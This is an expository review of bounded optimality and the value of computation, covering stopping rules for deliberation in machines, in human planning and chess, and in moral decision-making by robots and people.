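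The regress of deciding how to decide is a problem for metalevel rationality. A simple rule for controlling a chess program's search may be the best available over thousands of moves, even if it looks unjustified for a single move, where some other sequence of computations would probably have been better. A program that looked for the ideal sequence on every move would run out of time.

Russell and Subramanian define the best program as

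*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ L<sub>*M*</sub></sub> V(*l*, *M*, **E**)

Here *M* is the machine, L<sub>*M*</sub> is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, with a probability for each. V is the average value of what happens when program *l* runs on *M*, and "argmax" gives the program with the highest V.

This definition has no separate term for time spent thinking. If a program spends a minute on metareasoning, or on reasoning about metareasoning, the patient waits a minute, and V already reflects the harm. The program doesn't have to prove that it is the best, or even represent its own aims, so the definition involves no regress.

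The definition also requires only what a machine can do. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs must have the best expected results at chess under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which.

Designers still have to look for it, and their time is limited too. They can spread the effort of the search over every decision the program will make, as astronomers do when they prepare Mill's almanac. This can justify a great deal of design work, but it doesn't tell the designers when to stop improving the program. The regress has moved from the agent to its designers, who can usually spare an extra hour more easily.

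Which program is optimal also depends on what the designers can change. As Horvitz explains in *Bounded optimality*, different constraints on hardware and software define different classes of bounded optimality. A program that is best for an old computer may be a poor choice if the owner could buy a new one. Dennett had raised the same difficulty about the philosophy department and its fellowship.

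### Sorting the mail

To show that designers can sometimes find the best program, Russell and Subramanian studied a machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine gets a signal when the next letter arrives. If it is still working on the current one, the two letters will jam unless the machine immediately sorts the current one using its best answer so far or rejects it.

Suppose it has a fast neural network that takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one that takes 4 seconds and is right 95% of the time. A rejected letter is worth nothing. The best program depends on how the value of an answer changes with time:

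- With a known deadline, the machine should run the most accurate network that can finish. If it has 3 seconds, it should use the fast one.
- With a constant cost of time, it should run the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting that cost. At 0.1 per second, the slow network is better, at 0.55 to 0.50. At 0.2 per second, the fast one is better, at 0.40 to 0.15.
- With an uncertain deadline, it may do best to run several networks in order.

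For the last case, suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. The fast network alone would sort 54% of letters correctly, and the slow one 57%. If the machine runs the fast network first and then the slow one, it will have a fast answer when the next letter arrives between 1 and 5 seconds later, and a slow answer after that. It therefore sorts

0.4 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 71.5%

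of letters correctly.

Russell and Subramanian gave methods for finding the best sequence and tested them in a simulation with 40 possible networks. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the arrival times varied more. An engineer can achieve bounded optimality in this small world, but the designers chose only from sequences of ready-made networks, which are a tiny fraction of the programs that a computer could run.

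### A universal program that cannot tell when to stop

For larger problems, Russell and Subramanian proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Computer scientists often call an algorithm optimal if no other is faster by more than a constant factor on large problems. Similarly, a program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some fixed number *k* for which

V\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ V\*(*l′*, *M*, *n*)

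for every rival program *l′* and every sufficiently large *n*. Here *n* measures the complexity of the environment, V\* is the worst result at that complexity, and *kM* is a machine *k* times as fast. A program that meets this standard needs only a faster machine to match any rival. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine instead of allowing more time, because these programs choose their own running times and delay may do harm.

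They then built a universal program that meets the standard without being designed for a particular deadline or cost of time. It runs a series of programs with doubling time limits, the same construction that gives the factor of four for interruptible algorithms. For the mail sorter, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 seconds, it would skip the first limit, run the fast network twice and then run the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it would have a 60% answer after 0.25 seconds and a 95% answer after 1.5 seconds, both earlier than any program could on the original machine.

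The universal program therefore always has a good answer ready, but it cannot in general determine when to use it. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can wait for it. If there is only a steady cost of time, there is no signal to wait for. Suppose the sorter has just obtained its 60% answer. On the original machine, the best program would have been the slow network at a cost of 0.1 per second and the fast one at 0.2. The sorter cannot determine which cost applies from the letter, the networks or the computer.

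Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving the program an aspiration level, the quality that the best program for that cost of time would have reached when it stopped. The universal program stops as soon as it reaches this level. Horvitz and Breese's curve shows where such a number could come from. At the ideal stopping time, the quality of the answer is

1 − *c*/*k*

which is 0.6 when the cost of delay is 0.04 and 0.2 when it is 0.08. This gives Simon's aspiration level an exact justification, but only for someone who already knows *c*.

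This is a serious problem for any claim that the right stopping point comes from reason alone. Two agents could have the same evidence, computer and program, reason without mistakes, and still be right to stop at different times because delay is worse for one of them. Better reasoning can help an agent discover the effects of delay, but how much those effects matter depends on what the agent values. The stopping point can still be non-arbitrary if the value placed on time is non-arbitrary, as when a postal service estimates the cost of delay from wages and the number of letters waiting.

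The universal program also requires that delay not change the ranking of actions, though it may make every action less valuable. This assumption is reasonable for sorting mail, since the correct bin doesn't change, but it fails for Horvitz's ventilator patient, whose best treatment can change while she waits.

### What the move to programs costs

The best program is best only for the situations its designers expect. In the mail example, the fast-then-slow sequence was best because letters could arrive at any time within 10 seconds. If they always arrived exactly 4.5 seconds apart, the next letter would interrupt the slow network every time, and the sequence would sort only 60% correctly. The slow network alone would sort 95% correctly.

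The machine can learn some of what it needs from experience. Russell and Subramanian showed that if each learned network is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the estimates of quality are within ε<sub>*q*</sub>, the resulting program loses at most ε + 2ε<sub>*q*</sub>. Given enough examples, this bound holds with high probability. They left learning running times and deadlines to later research. They also assumed that future situations would resemble past ones, which is a safer assumption for a mail sorter than for an agent whose decisions change the world. They noted that an agent's own learning might change the situations it meets.

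Even with the right probabilities, the best program can choose badly in a particular case. When letters can arrive at any time within 10 seconds, one letter in ten gives the machine between 4 and 5 seconds. The fast-then-slow program uses the fast network's answer for these letters, although the slow network could have finished if it had started immediately. The designers should still keep the fast network, because removing it would lower the overall success rate from 71.5% to 57%.

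Russell and Subramanian compare bounded optimality to the shift in moral philosophy from act to rule utilitarianism. Act utilitarians judge each act by its consequences, while rule utilitarians judge rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. Bounded optimality similarly judges a general policy instead of single decisions. But they point out that philosophers made this shift because what is rational for individuals can conflict with what is rational for society, not because the best act is hard to compute. Hofstadter's button puzzle shows this kind of conflict, since a group can do worse when each member calculates separately.

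Rule utilitarianism and bounded optimality also treat exceptions differently. A rule utilitarian has to explain why someone should keep a rule after seeing that breaking it would do more good. Bounded optimality avoids this problem. If a program can recognize an exception reliably enough and with little enough computation, doing so improves its average results, so the best program will include the check. The mail sorter makes its mistakes because it cannot predict that the next letter will arrive in 4.5 seconds, not because it follows a rule after detecting an exception.

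Bounded optimality also doesn't make every action of the best program right, because Bales's distinction between the right act and the method of finding it still applies. Someone who defends a harmful decision by saying that the best program produced it still needs a moral argument, because the definition of the best program doesn't contain one.

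## 2012–2022: Computed and learned stopping policies, and tests on people

Hay and colleagues, who first presented their work in 2012, removed Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption by treating a whole stretch of thinking as one problem. They described it as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a situation in which an agent makes a series of choices and each choice affects what it faces next. Engineers normally use such models for events in the world, such as a robot's movements. In the version for thinking, the metalevel decision problem:

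- A state is what the agent believes after the computations it has run so far.
- An action is either another computation or "stop".
- Each computation has a cost, and stopping earns the expected value of whichever action then looks best.

The best policy, which gives the best choice in every state, satisfies

V(*b*) = max{ U(*b*), max<sub>*c*</sub> [ Σ<sub>*b′*</sub> p(*b′* | *b*, *c*) V(*b′*) − cost(*c*) ] }

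Here *b* is what the agent believes now, U(*b*) is the expected value of acting on it, and *b′* is what the agent might believe after computation *c*. If U(*b′*) replaced V(*b′*), this would be the single-step rule, because the agent would have to act after one more computation. With V(*b′*), the agent can choose again after *c*, so a computation that is useless on its own can still be worth running as the first of several. Hansen and Zilberstein's equation for monitoring an algorithm has the same form, but this equation also determines which computation to run next.

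### How long the best policy deliberates

Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0.5 or a risky one worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The risky action's chance of success is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent thinks these equally likely. It can simulate the risky action as often as it likes, but each simulation reduces its payoff by 0.005. A simulated success doubles the odds that the chance is 2/3 and a failure halves them, so one of each returns the agent to its original beliefs. The best policy is to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and raises the expected payoff by 0.05, or by 0.032 after subtracting 0.005 per simulation.

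Knowing the true chance of success would be worth 1/12, or about 0.083. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation, which is about 17 here. In a single run, however, there may be no limit. The first two simulations cancel out four times in nine. About once in 650 runs, eight pairs in a row cancel out, and the agent then goes on to spend more than perfect information is worth. Continuing is still rational because the agent's beliefs are the same as when it started, and what it has already spent doesn't affect whether the next simulation is worthwhile.

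Some problems do have a firm limit. If the risky action's chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the safe action is worth λ, the best policy never runs more than

λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3

simulations, where *c* is the cost of each. That is 47 when λ is 0.5 and *c* is 0.005. Each simulation tends to shift the estimate less than the one before, so eventually none is worth its cost.

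### Why exact solutions are rare

A program can calculate the best policy for problems this small, but the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly as options are added. Scoring each option separately and examining the one with the highest score also doesn't usually give the best policy. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If a third option is known to be worth 0, the agent should examine A first. If the third option is known to be worth 1, the agent should examine B first, even though A and B are unchanged, because it can fall back on the third option if B turns out to be worth only 0.25.

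The "blinkered" policy, a practical compromise, considers any number of further computations about one option while treating the others as fixed. In a test with 25 options, it clearly beat the other methods tried. The single-step rule soon stopped because no single further computation could change its choice.

They also tested a related method in the Go program Pachi, on a small 9 by 9 board. Their version chose which of its possible next moves to simulate by using an upper estimate of the value of information. Deeper in the tree it kept the usual slot-machine formula, because they had nothing better to propose. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* criticizes the theory for applying only at the root of a search tree. The program also stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With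 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard version. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 games, so this result is unlikely to be due to luck.

In principle, the threshold is the value one more simulation would have on a later move, because a simulation used now can't be used then. Hay and colleagues were unsure whether this value could be estimated accurately, so they tried several thresholds and chose one that led to wins. The ambulance service could similarly base its thirty-second rule on past calls.

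### Learning when to stop

In *Learning to select computations*, researchers at Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems had a program learn its policy from practice. They called the method Bayesian metalevel policy search. The exact value of a computation is too hard to calculate, but before costs it normally lies between two numbers that are easier to find. The lower one is the single-step value. The upper one is the value of perfect information, since no amount of thinking can be worth more than knowing everything relevant. The program therefore estimates the value of a computation as a mixture:

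VOC ≈ *w*<sub>1</sub> VOI<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> VPI + *w*<sub>3</sub> VPI<sub>sub</sub> − *w*<sub>4</sub> cost

VOI<sub>1</sub> is the single-step value before costs, VPI is the value of perfect information, and VPI<sub>sub</sub> is the value of perfect information about only the facts the computation concerns. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because an agent that plans on several computations incurs the cost of all of them. For the dispatcher with two checks to make, each with a cost of 0.1, the single-step value is 0 and perfect information is worth 0.25. Weights of 0, 1, 0 and 1.5 give 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1, which equals the true value because she makes 1.5 checks on average.

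To find good weights, the program tries one set on thousands of simulated decisions and records the average result, minus a penalty for computation. A statistical method called Bayesian optimization then picks the next set to try. The program has only three free numbers to learn, so it needs much less training than general-purpose reinforcement learning.

In the simplest test, the program could run up to 29 computations before predicting which of two outcomes would occur, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The researchers could solve this problem exactly, so they could find the weights that best fitted the true values. At a cost of 0.001 per computation, the weights were 0.76 for perfect information, 0.46 for the single-step value and 4.5 for the cost. At a cost of 0.1, they were 0, 1 and 1, which gives the single-step rule. That rule therefore works when the cost is high, because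 an agent would want at most one more computation, but it stops too early when the cost is low.

The next two tests were choosing among two to five options and planning a route through a branching tree. The figures are average rewards minus costs.

| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a route, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 | Too slow to calculate for the larger trees |
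| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned policy | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Single-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always thinking as long as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On the smaller trees, where the researchers could calculate the best policy, the learned one achieved 98.4% of its reward.

In their most realistic test, an emergency manager has 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20. Each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage, so not evacuating has an expected cost of 2 and she should evacuate. As with the dispatcher's two checks, one simulation of a city is worth nothing, because even a reassuring result only makes staying as good as evacuating, but two together are worth about 0.29.

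The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. Because the policy was trained in advance, choosing a simulation took only a few thousandths of a second, while running one took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. However, the manager had a fixed number of simulations, so the policy only had to choose which to run. The method also requires an exact model of how each computation changes the program's beliefs, which few real programs have.

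### One sample may be enough

Psychologists have used the same mathematics to study people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, presented resource rationality, the view that minds make the best use of limited time and effort, as a research programme. A researcher specifies a task, the mental operations a person could use and the time and effort each takes, then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do. If people do something else, the researcher looks for a limit that the model left out. This can lead to discoveries, but a researcher who can always add another limit can explain almost any behaviour. The most convincing tests therefore measure the time and effort separately.

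An early puzzle for this approach was that people seem to think too little. When people are asked how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, their answers match real baking times well on average. But individual answers vary as much as the baking times themselves, as if each person had recalled one or two cakes. In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues asked whether thinking so little could be the best use of people's time.

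In their model, a person choosing between two actions imagines possible states of the world, called samples, and takes the action that is better in most of them. More probable states come to mind more often. Suppose acting takes 2 seconds, each sample takes 0.4 seconds, and a right choice earns a point while a wrong one loses one. If all degrees of uncertainty are equally common, the results are as follows.

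| Samples per decision | Right choices | Decisions per minute | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 25 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 18.75 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 15 | 6.4 |

Even with unlimited samples, only 75% of the choices would be right, so the first sample brings most of the possible improvement. Vul and colleagues calculated that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. They guessed that ratios near ten are typical of laboratory experiments, but they had no direct measurement of how long a mental sample takes.

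They did test one prediction, that people should take more samples when more is at stake. In many experiments, people who learn that one lever pays out 70% of the time pull it on about 70% of trials. This wins 58% of the time, while always pulling it would win 70%. A person who took one sample per decision would match the odds in this way. Across 25 such studies, the estimated number of samples rose with the money that better decisions would earn (a correlation of 0.61). This supports the theory, but the studies differed in many other ways, and the researchers inferred the number of samples from people's choices.

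The model also assumes a long series of similar decisions, in which time saved on one can be used for the next, so it doesn't justify a quick guess about a single important decision. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where someone who takes one sample will fail to imagine the loaded chamber five times in six. With a 1% risk of disaster, even ten samples would miss it about 90% of the time. They suggest that people could avoid this by sampling extreme outcomes more often than their probability implies.

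### How far people look ahead

The *Learning to select computations* team and two new colleagues published four experiments on human planning in 2022. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web on a computer screen. Each of the 16 places it could visit hid a reward of −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. To make planning visible, the researchers let participants click on places to reveal their rewards before moving, with a three-second wait after each click. Participants could stop clicking whenever they liked and then make three moves. The researchers calculated the best policy exactly, even though there were more than four billion possible patterns of revealed rewards.

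In the first experiment, 95 people did this 25 times each. They earned 0.92 points less per round than the best policy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have. This is strong evidence that they looked in the right places. It can't show that they made the right number of clicks, because the researchers had to use the clicks themselves to estimate how much each person minded waiting.

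The best policy stops mainly when one route is well ahead of the next best, because looking further is then unlikely to change the choice. The size of this lead affected the policy's decision to stop nearly five times as strongly as the value of the best route did. For the participants, the lead's effect was only about twice as strong as that of the best route's value. They relied relatively more than the policy did on having found a good route, as Simon's satisficers would.

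People also changed how far ahead they looked. In the second experiment, with 298 participants, the spider chose among four five-step paths. People tended to check the start of several paths when the large rewards and penalties were all on the first step, but followed one path to its end before trying another when the large amounts were all on the last step. In the third experiment, participants could click anywhere, and those who knew the largest amounts were at the end usually looked there first. Overall, the best policy predicted people's clicks better than any of the simpler strategies in seven of eight settings, while the single-step rule generally predicted them poorly.

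People kept planning forwards even when there was no reason to. In a version of the third experiment where rewards were equally large everywhere, 92.4% of clicks followed the order in which the spider would travel, compared with 75.5% under the best policy. This did little harm, because planning strictly forwards worked nearly as well. The researchers suggested that people find it easier to imagine what an action leads to than what could have led to a given result.

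### Thinking time in chess

The spider task replaced silent thought with clicks, and its designers chose the delay. Online chess avoids both problems, because players think as they normally would and the game's own clock limits their time. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025; preprint 2022), Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues analysed about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose a move after a very shallow search and again after a search 15 half-moves deep. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in the player's chance of winning between the two moves.

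Players thought for longer when deeper search would help more. In one-minute games, they spent about 0.67 seconds more on a move when deeper search would have raised their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it would have made no difference. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more. Both are about 1% of the starting time. The effect was modestly stronger in better players. Better players may also search further, as *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) reports for another board game.

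A player can't know in advance what a deeper search would reveal, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit that allowed for this uncertainty. It predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even when the first move was in fact the best, players thought for longer if they had good reason to doubt it. According to the value of computation, they should, because a check can be worth making even if it turns out to change nothing.

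They measured the cost of time from the games themselves, by counting how often players in similar positions won with different amounts of time left. Losing ten seconds matters much more to a player with fifteen seconds left than to one with nine minutes. Russell and Wefald's Othello program used a cost of time adjusted by hand, whereas here the researchers derived it from the rules of the game and the record of results. In both the best policy computed from this cost and the players' behaviour, thinking time rose with the benefit of thinking, but less and less steeply, and was longer in slower games. The researchers chose by hand the number that converts Stockfish's running time into human thinking time, so the comparison can't show whether players think for the right number of seconds. People also take longer over difficult choices in general, which could explain part of the pattern.

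Players departed from this policy in how they responded to the clock. Under it, they should play faster as their time runs down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game. They should also think for equally long in similar positions with the same time left, whether the game began with three minutes or ten, but they did not. Russek and colleagues suggest that players learn a typical pace for each kind of game and stick to it. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, the economist Greg Howard (2021) used millions of online moves to compare what players gained from an extra second with what they lost by having less time later. Skilled players' behaviour was consistent with balancing the two, but weak players adjusted too little when they were short of time.

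Chess players and participants in the spider task had a known goal, rules that penalized every second or click, and a result within minutes. Many of the chess players also had years of practice. Participants in the spider task looked far ahead, although people in other settings often neglect distant consequences. The task's designers thought the difference might be due to practice with immediate feedback, which moral decisions rarely provide.

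## 2014–2025: Stopping rules applied to moral decisions

A machine that judges its actions by their consequences can fail people by not choosing an action in time. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small wheeled robot that sometimes failed this way. They named it A, after Isaac Asimov, and had it cross an arena with a virtual hole in the floor. Other robots, which could not detect the hole, stood in for people.

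Every half second, a simulator predicted the next ten seconds for each of about 30 actions A could take. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 futures of ten seconds each. With the same computing time, A could have compared 60 futures of five seconds or 15 of twenty. In the researchers' illustration, each outcome had a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal) for A and another for the person. If every action left the person equally safe, A chose the one safest for itself. Otherwise, it chose the one least dangerous for the person. A would therefore bump into the person, at a danger of 4 to each of them, rather than stay safe and let the person fall into the hole.

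When A had one robot to protect, it turned that robot away from the hole every time. The researchers then sent two robots toward the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time, so in about 14 runs it saved neither. A had no way to choose between two equally urgent rescues, so it could head for both and reach neither. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes one such run as "dithering." In other runs, A succeeded because small differences in where and when the robots started made one of them appear to be in danger first.

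A finished its calculation every half second, then started again with no memory of its last choice, so a faster computer would not have solved the problem. When two rescues are equally good, thinking longer about which to attempt has no value, and an agent that followed the value of computation would pick either one and act. A coin toss would probably have saved one robot in nearly every run. Winfield and his colleagues deliberately left out a tie-break because they thought it should be based on ethics, not engineering.

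They also set the ten-second limit by hand. It suited robots that moved about a metre in that time, but a limit that is too short can reverse a moral choice. *Bounded Morality*, by Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, gives an example from content moderation. An online group has two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. The moderator can sanction only the extremists, or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarization at first, but they also cause resentment, which fades slowly. Scores closer to zero are better.

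| Steps examined | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, and does about 0.32 worse in the long run than one who looks ten steps ahead. A moderator can also use extra computing time to tell more people apart. If she saves effort by treating the extremists and the connector as a single group, she cannot choose the better option, however far ahead she looks. In this model, the work needed to simulate one course of events is proportional to the number of steps multiplied by the number of people and relationships. The moderator can use the model to divide a fixed computing budget between looking further ahead and distinguishing more people, but not to decide how large the budget should be.

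### Rules that take hours to follow

Following rules can be as slow as predicting consequences. Kasenberg (2019), in *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics*, describes an algorithm that takes a list of explicit norms and looks for the behaviour that violates them least, even when they conflict. In toy environments, it ran quickly with three or four norms but could take hours with seven or eight, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. If four norms took one second and eight took two hours, for example, each extra norm would multiply the time by about nine, and a ninth would bring it to about 18 hours.

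Kasenberg named the problem after a character in the television comedy *The Good Place*, an ethicist who reasons so exhaustively about every choice that he never acts in time to do much good. The trolley problem also leaves out time. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. If the trolley is miles away, the bystander can walk over and warn the workers, but if it is almost upon them, he can't decide soon enough to save anyone. Between these extremes, he has to divide his time between weighing the two options and looking for a third, such as shouting, and deciding how to divide the time also takes time.

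*The Good Place* treats excessive deliberation as a personal failing. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that a machine should not count as moral if it deliberates for so long that it almost always does nothing.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, found that most of the problems set by consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics are intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them exactly grows too fast for any realistic computer. His introductory example is a salad bar with 30 ingredients that may taste quite different in combination. They make more than a billion possible salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take 34 years. Stenseke concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible. Like Conitzer and Sandholm's results on metareasoning, this does not rule out machines that approximate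 well.

### When to question a maxim

In 2023, Agrawal and Danks proposed a way to combine quick rules with slow calculation. Their agent follows moral maxims, which are principles such as "do no harm" that usually lead to the right act. For each maxim, she decides whether to consider overriding it and, if she does consider it, whether to override it. Agrawal and Danks call this approach maxim consequentialism because they assume, for the sake of argument, that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

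Suppose that following the maxim has a value of 0. Overriding it is equally likely to gain 2*N* or lose 2*N*, and the agent can find out which by thinking for a time *t*. If she finds that overriding would bring a gain, she overrides the maxim and gets 2*N*. If she finds that it would bring a loss, she follows the maxim and gets 0. Before costs, the analysis is therefore worth

0.5 × 2*N* + 0.5 × 0 = *N*.

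She should analyze the decision if *N* is greater than the value of the time *t* this would take, and otherwise follow the maxim at once. In a low-stakes case, where she could gain or lose only a tiny 2ε, the analysis is worth ε, which is almost certainly too little to justify the time.

Agrawal and Danks apply this to a friend who asks where his weapon is. The agent knows where it is but would prefer him not to have it. Her maxim is to tell the truth, and it may be a close call whether a lie is even worth considering. If the friend has become mentally ill and she believes he will hurt someone, the value of considering a lie far outweighs the moment of thought it takes.

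The calculation assumes even odds, which often makes deliberation look more valuable than it is. If overriding a well-tested maxim would do good in only one such case in a hundred, with the same amounts at stake, the analysis is worth 0.01 × 2*N*, or *N*/50. To know which odds apply, she needs a record of how often the maxim has been wrong, and people rarely keep one for promises or lies.

### Rule worship and collapse

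Maxim consequentialism resembles rule consequentialism, the broader family that includes rule utilitarianism. Critics accuse rule consequentialism of rule worship, which means keeping a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. They also argue that it collapses into act consequentialism if people add an exception for every such case. The rules would then, they say, recommend exactly what act consequentialism does and be far too complicated to use.

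Agrawal and Danks compare maxims to the principles that chess players use, such as controlling the centre of the board. A good player gives up the centre if she sees a forced checkmate in three moves, but she doesn't search exhaustively for one on every turn. Similarly, their agent avoids rule worship because she will override a maxim when deliberation is worth the effort and she finds through it that overriding is better.

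They reply to the charge of collapse that the agent can analyse a case more or less thoroughly. Suppose she can choose a brief analysis that is right 75% of the time, a longer one that is right 95% of the time, or a full one that is always right. An analysis that is right with probability *q* is worth *N*(2*q* − 1), minus 1 for the brief analysis, 4 for the longer one, or 20 for the full one. The table gives the value after this subtraction.

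| *N* | No analysis | Brief | Longer | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.1 | −19 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −15 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | −10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 499 | 896 | 980 |

She calculates like an act consequentialist only in the last row. In the other rows, she does better by following a simple maxim or quickly checking whether it applies, so she doesn't need a long list of exceptions.

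Agrawal and Danks's account works as a description of how to decide, but it gives maxims no moral weight of their own. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross imagined someone who could produce 1,000 units of good for one person by keeping a promise, or 1,001 for another by breaking it. Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify breaking the promise. On Agrawal and Danks's account, an agent who had to work out these figures would keep her word, because a difference of 1 would hardly be worth the effort. But in Ross's example she already knows the figures, so keeping the promise saves her no effort and she should break it. Someone who shares Ross's view will want a different account of rightness, and Agrawal and Danks allow for one.

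Agrawal and Danks also use their account to explain how people behave. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. People tend to give away a smaller share when the total is larger, perhaps $5 out of $10 but $200 out of $500. On their reading, a larger sum makes it more worthwhile to reconsider the norm of fairness. They do not say that the players are right to keep more. A larger sum is also more tempting, and Hare's worry about people who "cook" their moral thinking applies to this kind of deliberation.

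### Rare disasters

An agent who is wondering whether to override a maxim can easily miss a rare disaster if she imagines only a few outcomes. Agrawal and Danks illustrate this with Russian roulette, as Vul and colleagues did, and give it a thrill worth 1 if the player survives and a loss of a billion if he dies. Suppose he imagines possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities and refuses to play only if at least one of them is death. After *n* samples, he refuses with probability

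1 − (5/6)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Ten samples give him only about an 84% chance of refusing, and he needs 51 to reach 99.99%.

They also suggest the same remedy, extra sampling of extreme outcomes, and take a formula for it from earlier work by Falk Lieder and colleagues. The player samples each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by its distance from the gamble's average value. Death is a fifth as likely as survival but five times as far from the average, so each comes to mind half the time. One sample would therefore reveal the danger 50% of the time, and the player would need 14 samples for a 99.99% chance of refusing, not one as Agrawal and Danks state. Fourteen is still far fewer than 51. However, the formula requires the gamble's average value, which the player is trying to estimate, so he could follow it only roughly.

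A firm maxim against playing with loaded guns saves a person from having to deliberate about whether to do it. Agrawal and Danks explain the taboo on incest similarly, since incest usually carries a small risk of serious harm. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no bad effects. Most people condemned it but struggled to say why. Agrawal and Danks argue that people had little to gain from reconsidering the maxim for such an unusual case, so it was rational to apply it without further thought. This explains people's first answers better than it explains why they kept to them when Haidt's team pressed for reasons, because by then they were already deliberating.

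Deciding whether to question a maxim also takes thought, which brings back the regress. Agrawal and Danks reply in a footnote that people approximate the value of deliberation instead of calculating it. They cite evidence from learning experiments and chess that people sensibly adjust how much they think. They leave open which shortcuts people use and whether those shortcuts are learned or inherited.

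This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the regress would paralyse people. It gives less reassurance that people stop at the right point in moral decisions, which rarely bring the quick feedback that chess players get. It also gives engineers no approximation to build into a machine. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) defends a more direct response to the regress, which separates the question of how to deliberate from the question of how to act.

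### Patients in line and blue doors

If people ration their moral thinking in this way, they should follow simple rules when little is at stake and think harder when the stakes are higher. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on 200 people, 50 in each of four conditions.

Half of the participants read about a doctor at an urgent-care clinic with ten patients in line. The simple rule is first come, first served, but the first patient never had the most severe symptoms. Symptoms ranged from mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and from moderate to severe in the high-stakes version, with the same relative differences between patients. The other participants read about Hank, whom a stranger offers money to paint ten of his neighbours' front doors blue. The offer was $50,000 or $5 million, depending on the version. The simple rule is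 to leave other people's property alone, but the neighbours might well agree to a blue door in return for a share of the money.

Participants rated how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and to break it, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). The researchers also asked three language models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, the questions 50 times each. The table lists the average ratings for low stakes first, then high stakes.

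| | Clinic: follow rule | Clinic: break rule | Doors: follow rule | Doors: break rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.4 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.4 → 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 3.3 → 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 6.0 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 5.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 3.5 → 5.1 |

People moved away from the rule in both stories when the stakes were higher, and all four changes were statistically significant. Their open-ended answers showed the same shift. More of them chose a sicker patient over the first in line, and when $5 million was on offer, many thought Hank should give the neighbours about half, as he might have to if they could bargain with him.

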